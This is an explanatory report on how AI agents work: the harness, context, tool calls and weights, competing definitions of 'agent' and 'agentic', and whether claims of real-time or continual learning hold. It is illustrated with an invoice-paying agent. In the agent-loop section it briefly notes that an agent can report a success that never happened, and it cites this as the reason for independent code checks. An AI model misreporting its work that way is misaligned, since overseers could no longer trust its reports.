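# AI agents that are said to learn in real time: what "agentic" and "adaptive" mean, and how far the claims hold

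## What is inside a product sold as a learning agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses the next steps toward a goal and carries them out through other software. Developers have built agents for work such as programming, research and customer service. Many companies that sell agents also promise that the product learns in real time from the business that uses it. Improving through use is separate from acting without step-by-step direction, and an agent can work without such direction for years and not improve.

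For example, an accounts agent at a manufacturing company reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order in the company's database, and can issue payments. Nearly all the suppliers quote prices in dollars, but one, which sells hinges, quotes in cents.

### The model and its weights

A language model takes in text and adds to it one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes which tokens are likely to come next, given the text so far, and adds one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, a model completes it more or less at random. After training on a great many sentences, it is more likely to add "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible and the choice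 among them is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

Training changes the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what the model computes. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make a better prediction more likely. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses.

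Using a model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The computer applies the weights to new text without changing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that the deployed model learns nothing from its conversations. Developers do release updates, but in discrete steps. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and replace the old one. OpenAI, for instance, uses some of what people type into its products to develop later models, and lets users opt out. So if an accounts clerk corrects the agent today, the correction might slightly influence a future model, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that made the mistake.

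### Context, tool calls and the harness

A model's weights may well encode that a dollar has a hundred cents, but they contain nothing about one hinge supplier's habits. The model has to get that kind of information from its context, the text it works from on the current task, which includes instructions, documents and the conversation so far.

The context has a maximum size. Current models from the AI company Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5.2, accept up to a million tokens, while some of its other models stop at 200,000, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. A million tokens is roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, by the estimate in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The model's own output and every document the agent opens count toward the limit. Accuracy and recall also decline as the context grows.

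The model only produces text, so it relies on other software to carry out actions such as payments. It requests these actions through tool calls. A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names an operation and supplies its inputs. For a payment, the inputs might be a supplier, an order number and an amount in dollars. Ordinary software reads the call, performs the operation and returns the result as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool and the results it returns, but not the code that runs it.

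The software that does this belongs to the harness, meaning everything in the system except the model: the instructions, tools, stored memory and control code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, adopts the definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. These terms are new, and people use them loosely. A glossary from the AI platform Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the model, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for both.

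*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test. A harness must have a loop, tools, management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops, and without tools it cannot touch the database. If the context is not managed, old results pile up and crowd out useful ones. Without an independent control, no one can tell whether the output accurately describes what the system did. Macedo lists learning among the features a harness does not need.

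*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that changing only the harness changes what a fixed model can do. A product can therefore improve because an engineer rewrote its instructions, even if the agent has learned nothing.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Other agents follow much the same one:

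1. The harness assembles the first context from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's goal.
2. The model produces output, which is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call.
3. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context.
4. The harness sends the enlarged context back to the model, which produces its next output.
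5. The cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call in it.

An operator can also stop the loop from outside. Anthropic's developer guide describes caps on turns and spending, and permission rules that approve some tools in advance, block others or make the agent wait for a person. When a rule blocks a call, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries another route or reports that it cannot go on. Without caps, the loop runs until the model's output ends it, even if the task is unfinished. An agent can report a success that never happened, so Macedo wants ordinary code to check what actually happened.

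Suppose a clerk gives the accounts agent the goal of matching invoice 7731 to its purchase order and paying the invoice if the two agree. The instructions, tool descriptions and goal take up 3,000 tokens. The harness also contains a rule, in ordinary code, that holds any payment above $10,000 until a person approves it. One run might go as follows.

| Turn | Tool call in the model's output | Result that the harness adds | Context afterwards |
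|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 7731 | Order 2204; 400 hinges; unit price 1,250; total 500,000; no currency sign | 3,400 tokens |
| 2 | Look up order 2204 | 400 hinges at $12.50; total $5,000 | 3,600 tokens |
| 3 | List earlier invoices and payments for this supplier | Invoice totals of 84,000, 120,000 and 310,000; payments of $840, $1,200 and $3,100 | 3,900 tokens |
| 4 | Pay $5,000 against order 2204 | Payment accepted, with a reference number | 4,100 tokens |
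| 5 | None; a message reports the payment and notes that the supplier quotes in cents | Nothing; the loop ends | 4,200 tokens |

After the second turn, the context holds two totals that differ by a factor of exactly 100. In the third turn, the model's output calls for a check of old payments, though no programmer wrote a rule requiring one at that point. The result resolves the discrepancy. Another run on the same invoice might skip this check, or stop and ask the clerk.

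The model might also mistake 500,000 for a dollar figure and request that payment, which the $10,000 rule would hold. But on a $60 order, the same mistake would produce a payment of $6,000, a hundred times too much, and the rule would let it through.

### What is left when the session ends

By default, using the agent does not change the model's weights. The model also retains nothing from one turn to the next. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole history, which grows with each turn, again with every request, so the apparent memory within a session comes from the harness resupplying that text.

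When the session closes, the harness stops supplying it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each session begins with a fresh context. Anthropic says knowledge carries over through instruction files that people write and notes that the agent saves for itself, both of which the harness loads as text at the start of the next session. The harness can also reopen a stored session with its full history. An accounts agent built with none of this would start on the next hinge invoice with the same 3,000 tokens and face the same puzzle. It might solve the puzzle the same way, because the $5,000 payment is now in the company's records for a later run to look up, but the agent itself would not have changed.

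Keeping one session open indefinitely doesn't solve the problem either. Invoice 7731 added 1,200 tokens. At that rate, a million-token context would be full after about 830 invoices, and the harness would have to compact it by replacing the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive this, so the remark about cents could easily be lost.

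A developer who wants the lesson to last has several techniques available, and most of them work on the weights.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as 10,000 invoices that clerks have already matched correctly. This produces a new version of the model, which somebody then has to test and install.

A less computationally demanding form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, called a LoRA adapter after the paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021). For a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of weights, which holds 100 million numbers, the adapter can be two smaller grids, 10,000 by 4 and 4 by 10,000. These multiply to give a grid of the original size but hold only 80,000 numbers in total. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of weights to train by a factor of 10,000. *Adaptation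 of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method typically matches the quality of full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on scores instead of examples. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt (for example, one point if the payment equals the amount on the order), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues note that this method is harder to keep stable than training on demonstrations.

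Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. The harness searches a store of documents or records for passages relevant to the current task and adds them to the context. A line such as "quotes in cents" in the supplier file could reach the model this way on every hinge invoice, and deleting the line would undo the lesson. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that the equivalent repair is much harder in a model's weights, where nobody has a reliable way to remove one thing the model has learned.

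A buyer of a product sold as a learning agent can start with two questions. The first is who chooses the steps. The model chose them in the run on invoice 7731, whereas in a workflow a programmer would have fixed the sequence in advance. Definitions of "agentic" differ on how much of that choice a product must leave to the model. The second question is what changes as a result of experience. People use "adaptive" for changes to the model's weights, to the notes and records around them, or only to the context of a run that is over in a minute.

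## What makes a system "agentic"?

In the run on invoice 7731, the model's output called for a check of old payments at a point where no programmer had planned one. Many engineers would call the system an agent for this reason. Other people use the word for software that works unattended or pursues a goal over a long period, or for several models working together. The same product can therefore be agentic by one definition and ordinary automation by another.

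### Definitions from the 1990s

Computer scientists were arguing about the word long before language models. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, recalled a remark by their colleague Carl Hewitt that "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers generally. They separated a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent is a piece of hardware or, more often, software with four properties:

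- Autonomy: it works without direct intervention from people or other systems, and has some control over its own actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time when something changes.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, as well as responding to events.

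Researchers who use the stronger notion of an agent also describe or build it in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. But such descriptions fit almost anything. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow the example of a light switch, which one could coherently describe as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. This description is no help, because the mechanical explanation is simpler. They therefore count something as an agent only if its simplest consistent description needs beliefs, desires and the like. The answer then depends partly on the observer, because an engineer who has read the control code may not need to talk about beliefs, while a clerk may find it indispensable.

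In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted a definition of an agent that would exclude ordinary software. The best-known textbook definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covered anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Every program meets that definition if input counts as sensing and output as acting. Franklin and Graesser's "autonomous agent" must also be part of the environment, sense and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and act in ways that affect what it senses later.

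A payroll program fails this test for two reasons. Its output does not normally change what it reads next, and it runs once, then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request also fails, but one that corrects words as a person types might pass. A thermostat passes. Franklin and Graesser accepted results like this as a risk of committing to any definition. They listed learning as optional, along with mobility and personality, so an agent under their definition need not be adaptive.

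### Workflows, agents and groups of agents

With language models, attention moved to what controls the sequence of steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) divides "agentic systems" into workflows, where code written in advance determines which model call or tool comes next, and agents, where the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

If the accounts product were built as a workflow, it might read the invoice, look up the order and compare the totals, then pay if they match or pass the case to a clerk if they don't. A model could still do the reading, because invoices come in many layouts. On invoice 7731, the workflow would find totals of 500,000 and 5,000 and pass the case on, because it has no step for looking up old payments. The clerk would have to work out that one total was in cents. In exchange, the company would get a product that follows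 the same path every time. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

The line between workflows and agents is somewhat blurry. Anthropic's list of workflows includes a pattern in which a central model breaks up a task and hands the pieces to other model calls. Programmers fix the overall pattern, but the model picks the subtasks.

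Still, engineers have largely settled on something like Anthropic's second category. Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, proposed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had earlier collected 211 definitions from readers and used a model to sort them into 13 groups. He found less agreement outside engineering, and singled out OpenAI as the largest source of confusion. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's current definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Its main criterion is the absence of supervision, so an unattended workflow could satisfy it.

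Public bodies often distinguish instead between one agent and several. *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares existing definitions. The OECD's summary of the results, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over longer periods with little supervision. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, all 18 sources that the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and many but not all mention adaptiveness.

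*Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), a survey of the terms published in August 2026 by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found no universally accepted definition. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office defines an agent so broadly that almost any software with some autonomy qualifies, while the Spanish data protection authority's definition requires a language model. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the OECD reserve "agentic AI" for coordinated agents, whereas the French advisory body CIANum uses a single definition for both "AI agent" and "agentic AI". People also use "conversational agent" for everything from the simplest chatbot to systems that can operate other software.

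A buyer who knows the OECD's usage would expect a product sold as agentic AI to contain several agents, but under Anthropic's usage it could be a fixed workflow with no agents.

### Properties that vary separately

These definitions combine several properties that a product can have in any combination. The easiest to separate are choosing steps and autonomy, meaning working without supervision. A workflow that pays matched invoices overnight with nobody watching has a lot of autonomy, even though programmers chose every step. A programming agent that chooses its own steps but asks permission before each command has very little autonomy.

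"Autonomy" also has an older meaning that involves learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, notes that many authors follow Russell and Norvig, who say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that definition, the overnight workflow has hardly any autonomy, even if people rarely check it. A seller and a buyer could agree that a product is "highly autonomous" while one means that it needs no supervision and the other means that it learns.

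The range of tools is a further matter. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. They describe it as having high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has the reverse. (The OECD uses "agency" differently, for the capacity to form goals and reason about them over the long term.)

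Nearly every definition mentions goals, but goals vary widely. A thermostat has one goal and one kind of action for reaching it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades goals by complexity, and contrasts switching off a light with choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. A goal is more complex when it breaks into subgoals, requires trade-offs, or comes with constraints, such as paying every invoice on time without overdrawing the account.

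Some definitions also require a task to last a minimum length of time. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues, reproduced by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, requires actions that keep contributing to goals "over an extended period of time". The run on invoice 7731 took five turns and might not qualify, though it easily meets Willison's definition. A task's length also doesn't show who chose the steps, since a workflow that waits for a supplier's reply can run for weeks.

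In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven official and private-sector definitions and call it a category error to equate agentic AI with a group of agents. One model in a loop, with permission to change a live database, can do much more damage than several models that have no tools and only pass messages to one another. Their objection seems right for judging risk, since access to the payment tool made a $6,000 payment on a $60 order possible without a second agent. The number of agents may still matter to whoever has to work out which of them made the mistake.

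### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which designers have built an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They grade it by the role left to the user. Applied to the accounts agent, the five levels would look like this:

1. Operator. The clerk plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help, for example to find the order that matches an invoice.
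2. Collaborator. The clerk and the agent divide the work between them, and the clerk can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and acts, but asks the clerk for knowledge and preferences, such as whether a supplier quotes in cents. The clerk can request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. Approver. The agent turns to the clerk only when it cannot proceed alone, because it needs a password or a signature on a large payment.
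5. Observer. The clerk can read the activity log and switch the agent off, and nothing else.

The accounts agent is at level 4 because a rule holds its payments above $10,000. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design decision. In their example, the agent has the same model, tools and request at every level, and the request is for a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. They see few cases for level 5, mainly closed environments where mistakes cannot affect the outside world and tasks so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

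Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. A tester first runs the agent alone, then gradually adds help from a user until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level. But a weak agent needs more help than a strong one, so this test would measure both capability and design, which they otherwise keep separate.

Scales like this have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are another example.

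A single number leaves out details such as how often a person must approve the agent's actions. If the company lowered the accounts agent's limit from $10,000 to $1, the agent would stay at level 4, but the clerk would have to approve nearly every payment. Feng and colleagues note that an agent at level 4 can be about as risky as one at level 5 if the only safeguard is a quick approval.

Agents at the same level of autonomy can also differ in the kind of authority they have. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes authority to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and machines work together. The accounts agent has the first two. It cannot start a task, because a clerk sets each goal, and it cannot rewrite the payment rule. A system may also have different levels of autonomy in different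 tasks.

An agent's level of autonomy also does not show how much harm it could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions. They grade autonomy separately from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. On their efficacy scale, a system with limited control in the physical world rates the same as one with intermediate control that has to act through people. They add that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and setting.

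Osmond and Jego reject levels of autonomy. They argue that an agent differs from a chatbot in kind because it has a loop with tools, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act wrongly treat the difference as one of degree. They are right that removing supervision from a chatbot without tools will never produce an agent. But once the loop exists, designers can vary how often a person has to step in, as the research example shows. A company needs to know both whether there is a loop and how much the agent may do before anyone checks. Someone also has to measure how much deployed agents actually do unsupervised, because people can't tell this from the design alone.

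### Five hard cases

The definitions agree fairly well about sophisticated systems and diverge on simple ones. The thermostat is the first of five examples. The second is a scripted process tool that copies figures from one screen to another by following recorded clicks, without a model. The third is a chatbot that searches a company's documents once for each question and then answers. The fourth is a fixed chain of model calls, in which one extracts the figures from an invoice, a second compares them with the order and a third drafts an email. The fifth is a coding agent that decides which files to open, edits them, runs tests and decides what to do about the failures.

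The table includes the definition from *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025). To meet it, a system must at least have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning in several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions.

| Case | Franklin and Graesser | Anthropic | OECD | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
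| Thermostat | Agent | Neither agent nor workflow | Autonomy without agency | Not an agent |
| Scripted process tool | Depends on whether it runs continuously | Neither agent nor workflow | Not an AI system | Not an agent |
| Chatbot that retrieves documents | Doubtful | Building block for agentic systems | Depends on whether answering counts as acting | Not an agent |
| Fixed chain of model calls | Not an agent | Workflow, hence "agentic" | Possibly an AI agent | Probably not an agent |
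| Coding agent | Agent | Agent | AI agent; "agentic AI" if several work together | Agent, if its record persists |

Some of these verdicts are stated in the sources. Franklin and Graesser count the thermostat as an agent, the OECD uses it as an example of autonomy without agency, Anthropic classifies the last two cases, and Bent excludes simple chatbots. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, though they leave some room for argument.

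With a small change, the chatbot would meet Willison's definition, which requires only that it run a tool in a loop to reach a goal. Its model would read the search results, request another search with different words, and continue until it had enough to answer. The chatbot would still change nothing in the company's records, so the French research institute Inria would not call it agentic. Inria, as Darous quotes it, reserves the term for autonomy in action as opposed to mere access to information.

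### Is the word too vague to use?

Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and Bent argues this has happened. For instance, two papers at the same AI conference used "agents" to mean, respectively, language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and systems trained by reinforcement learning for tasks like hide-and-seek. A benchmark for one would reveal little about the other, and Bent worries that policymakers will write rules around whichever definition they encounter first. Osmond and Jego think policymakers already have, and that rules about a system's "reasoning" miss the permissions and control code that determine what it can do.

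Lassiter and Bent add that the confusion affects users. They cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some participants did not understand when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how much it would do in response. A better definition might not solve this problem, because people could be just as unsure about a product that fits everyone's definition if its screen does not show what it is about to do.

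The usual reply is that a sharp boundary is unnecessary. Russell and Norvig meant the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide everything into agents and non-agents. Wooldridge and Jennings allowed that disagreements over terminology hardly matter if people are building useful applications. On this view, it is enough to grade a system on the relevant properties and report the grades. Bent mostly agrees, but grades only systems that meet the three minimum requirements. The grades cover environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time, learning and autonomy.

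Grades are more informative than a label, but researchers disagree about what to grade. Bent's five dimensions include learning, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four do not. Some decisions also need a yes or no, such as whether a law covers a product. Bent sets a threshold but applies it inconsistently. Learning is not one of the minimum requirements, and Bent accepts a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot improve with experience, yet excludes older expert systems partly because they do not learn. The loose everyday sense of "agentic" also makes it easy to sell ordinary automation, chatbots or assistants as agents, a practice called agent washing.

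### A working definition

In this report, an agent is a system in which a model chooses its own next steps and tool calls, in a loop, to reach a goal. This definition is close to Willison's and Anthropic's, and an engineer can check whether a system meets it by reading the control code and logs. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, even if a model carries out some of them. Autonomy is how much either kind of system does before a person must approve, correct or take over. "Agentic AI" is a looser label for systems that act toward goals with limited supervision, though some organizations reserve it for systems of several coordinated agents.

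By this definition, the coding agent is an agent, and the thermostat, the scripted tool and the fixed chain are not. The chatbot becomes an agent when its model decides whether to search again. Learning is not part of the definition.

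## What does "adaptive" mean, and when is it learning?

The European Union's AI Act treats learning and autonomy as separate properties. It defines an AI system as one that works with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". One of the Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use" (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). The OECD's definition of an AI system also includes adaptiveness, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*.

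The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that an adapted system may produce different results from the same inputs. They also say that the law requires some autonomy but not adaptiveness, because the definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive. A program that never learns after installation can therefore still be an AI system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. A legal commentary, Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, criticises the definition's references to "varying" autonomy and adaptiveness that "may" appear as "vagueness on top of vagueness".

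The Commission's description works fairly well as a test, in which the tester gives the system the same input before and after some experience and compares the results. A language model's results vary by chance, so the tester has to repeat this many times. The tester also has to decide what counts as input. Suppose the accounts agent has saved a note that the hinge supplier quotes in cents, and the harness loads the note along with each invoice. The system has adapted if the note is part of the system, but if the note is part of the input, only the input has changed. The guidelines count programs and storage devices as parts of the machine, which seems to favour treating the note as part of the system. That reading is also more useful to a buyer, who pays for the whole product.

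The OECD describes AI agents as systems that "adapt to changing inputs and contexts", which is a weaker requirement than learning. A program that handles large invoices differently from small ones arguably meets it, even if it would handle each the same way a year later.

### Five questions about a change

In the broad sense, adaptation is any change in a system's behaviour, however brief, caused by what it encounters in use. To find out what a seller means by the term, a buyer can ask what changes, how soon it changes, how long the change lasts, which users it affects, and who checks it. The table gives typical answers for five kinds of change. The delays are approximate because designs differ.

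| Case | What changes | Delay | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retries after an error | Context of the current run | Seconds | Until the session ends, or sooner if the harness compacts the context | The user of that session | Usually nobody |
| Agent stores a note | A record outside the model | Seconds to save; takes effect when the harness next loads it | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Everyone whose sessions load the note | Often nobody |
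| Agent rewrites its instructions | Text that guides every run | Minutes to days | Until the next rewrite | Everyone who uses that agent | Automated trial runs, sometimes a person |
| Developer or product updates the weights | The model, or an adapter added to it | Hours to weeks | Until later training overwrites it | Everyone who uses that version | Automated tests, sometimes a person |
| Vendor releases a new model | The whole model | Months | Until the vendor replaces it | All customers who switch | The vendor, and any customer who tests again |

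Changes to a model's weights can be temporary. A method called In-place TTT adjusts some of the weights while the model processes an input, then resets them before the next one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compares eight ways to update a language model, including In-place TTT. In one test, the model had to pick up a slow trend over several years of data. In-place TTT never did noticeably better than the original model, because each reset discarded the changes made for the previous input.

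An agent's instructions can also be rewritten before it is put to use, rather than while it works. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a system that maintains written skills for agents in companies with strict policies. It diagnoses failures, consolidates the findings, rewrites the skills, and scores each candidate version by running the agent with it. The system does this once, when the company builds its collection of skills. The agent then serves new cases without repeating the process, so it couldn't apply a lesson from this afternoon's case until the process was run again.

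Updating weights nightly is practical in some settings. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a system that predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware. LEAP records the measured speed of every job it places, and each night a program trains new models on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, holding back the most recent day for testing. Each run saves a numbered version that nobody can alter, and the production system then switches to it. A morning job can therefore affect the models' predictions the next day at the earliest.

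When a system updates automatically, it matters more who checks it, because a broken learner may look normal from outside. *From Data to Valves* (2026), an account of a self-learning controller for heating and ventilation, warns that a learner that accidentally restarts from scratch "serves noise while appearing healthy". Its designers prevented the software from starting if the saved model does not fit the program. Every night, they also score the exact file the system is about to load, because testing a similar file might miss a fault in this one.

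### The hinge supplier switches to dollars

Suppose the hinge supplier starts quoting in dollars instead of cents on 1 March. Its first invoice after the change, for 400 hinges, shows a total of 5,000 with no currency sign, and the order total is $5,000. By then the company has added a rule that rejects any payment that differs from the order.

An agent without notes might pay the right amount at once, because the two totals agree. But if it looks up earlier payments first, it will find that this supplier quotes in cents, and may request a payment of $50. The rule rejects the request, the rejection enters the context, and the model then requests $5,000. The correction takes seconds but is lost when the session ends, so the agent can make the same mistake on the next invoice.

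An agent that has saved "quotes in cents" starts out worse off, because the harness loads that line every time. After the rejection, the agent can replace it with "quotes in dollars", and the next invoice goes through on the first attempt. Then a February invoice arrives late, showing 84,000 for an $840 order, and the new note leads the agent to request $84,000. The rule stops the payment, but the agent has now confused cents and dollars in both directions, each time because of something it had learned correctly. The note should have included the date of the change.

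A version that rewrites its instructions might do better. At the end of the week, a program goes through the rejected payments and drafts a new instruction telling the agent to compare the invoice with the order and, if the totals differ by a factor of exactly 100, to check whether the supplier means cents. The program tests the draft on 200 old invoices and installs it if the agent makes fewer mistakes with it than without it. This takes hours or days, but the instruction covers both of the supplier's formats. It would also help with a new supplier of screws.

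The company needs examples to update the weights, and a supplier that sends one invoice a week provides very few. The choice of examples also matters. If the company copied LEAP's schedule and trained on the last 30 days, by early April nearly all the hinge invoices in the training data would be in dollars, and a late invoice in cents could again cause an error.

The vendor might release its next model in August. Unless the vendor has trained it on this company's data, the model will contain nothing about the hinge supplier. It may well be better at noticing that two totals differ by a factor of 100. That would help the company, but the improvement would not have come from the company's own experience.

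### Which of these happen in real time?

Engineers usually call a system real-time if it responds by a deadline set by the surrounding process. For a car's brakes the deadline is a fraction of a second, while for a payroll it may be the end of the month. A sensible deadline for learning is the next time the system needs what it has learned. By this standard, a nightly update is fast enough for a supplier that sends one invoice a week, but too slow if 300 invoices in the new format arrive on the same morning.

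"Real time" can also describe something other than the learning, such as the optimization in *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026). In it, de Menezes Rebello studies plants that separate gases by using pressure to make a solid material hold on to some of them. A neural network helps an optimizer choose the settings. When conditions at the plant change, the network needs retraining on new data from the plant. If the operators wait until the plant breaks one of its limits, it keeps running outside its specification while it settles and the data accumulate. When the change is gradual, the problem may take many cycles to show up. De Menezes Rebello therefore adds up small deviations from cycle to cycle and starts retraining once the total reaches a threshold, before the plant breaks a limit. Even when retraining comes in time, the optimizer works with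 a network that stays the same until the next retraining.

A retry is real-time adaptation, but saying the agent "learns in real time" is misleading, since the lesson is gone by the next session. A stored note counts as learning in real time if the agent saves it immediately and the harness loads it the next time it is relevant. Rewritten instructions count only if the trials finish before the next case that needs them, which is unlikely in a busy accounts department. Scheduled weight updates have to meet the same deadline, and "learns daily" would describe LEAP more clearly. A vendor's next release does not count under any reasonable deadline.

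An agent can also give different answers because its data has changed, without learning anything. If it looks up the current exchange rate, it will give a different answer tomorrow, and a seller could say that it uses real-time information. But the agent itself hasn't changed, and it would have done the same lookup when it was first deployed.

### Continual learning

*Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) defines online learning as updating a model when new data becomes available, instead of training it once on a fixed collection. That definition does not require the model to keep older knowledge. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) describes continual learning as adapting a model to data that changes over time without losing what it learned before. The loss of earlier abilities is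 called catastrophic forgetting.

The Berkeley researchers consider this incomplete, because a system could avoid forgetting and still not get much better at anything. They define continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a newsletter article about companies that sell such systems, gives a practical version in which a deployed system captures its experience, turns it into a lasting improvement, checks that nothing else has broken, and carries the improvement forward. The article points out that a product can pile up logs and documents and be no better on day 500 than on day one. Continual learning, then, is lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences without losing what the system learned earlier. The improvement may be in the weights, the instructions or the stored notes.

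A system can therefore do badly at what it has been taught, or lose earlier abilities while being taught, as *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) explains. The study uses a language model that turns operators' written requests into settings for computing resources. Prices and workloads change, so the best settings for the same request can change too. The hinge supplier's invoices pose the same problem, since a total of 5,000 meant $50 in February and $5,000 in March.

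An agent can store new facts without getting better at its task. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a maintenance chatbot that has worked on a Bosch production line for eight months. It answers questions from a store of past maintenance problems. Users flag bad answers, and a dashboard shows which stations have no history in the store, so that the plant's IT staff can add it. The added history lets the chatbot answer questions about old faults at those stations, but does not make it better at diagnosing a fault nobody has seen before.

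Adding facts can still be very useful, because most faults may be ones somebody has seen before. Of the chatbot's 10,664 answers, users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, which is 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the answers that users did not flag, so the true share could be higher. A single rate for the whole period also doesn't show whether mistakes became rarer as the store grew.

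A tester can separate remembering from improving by trying the system on material it has not yet seen. The Berkeley researchers use two measures. Forward transfer is the system's score on a new stage of work just before it trains on that stage, minus the original system's score. Backward transfer is its final score on an earlier stage, minus its score right after training on that stage. They average both over the stages. For example, if a new accounts agent handles 60% of an unfamiliar supplier's invoices correctly, and 75% after working only on other suppliers' invoices, the forward transfer is 15 points. If its score on the first supplier it worked with has meanwhile fallen from 95% to 80%, the backward transfer is minus 15 points, which means the agent has forgotten some of what it learned.

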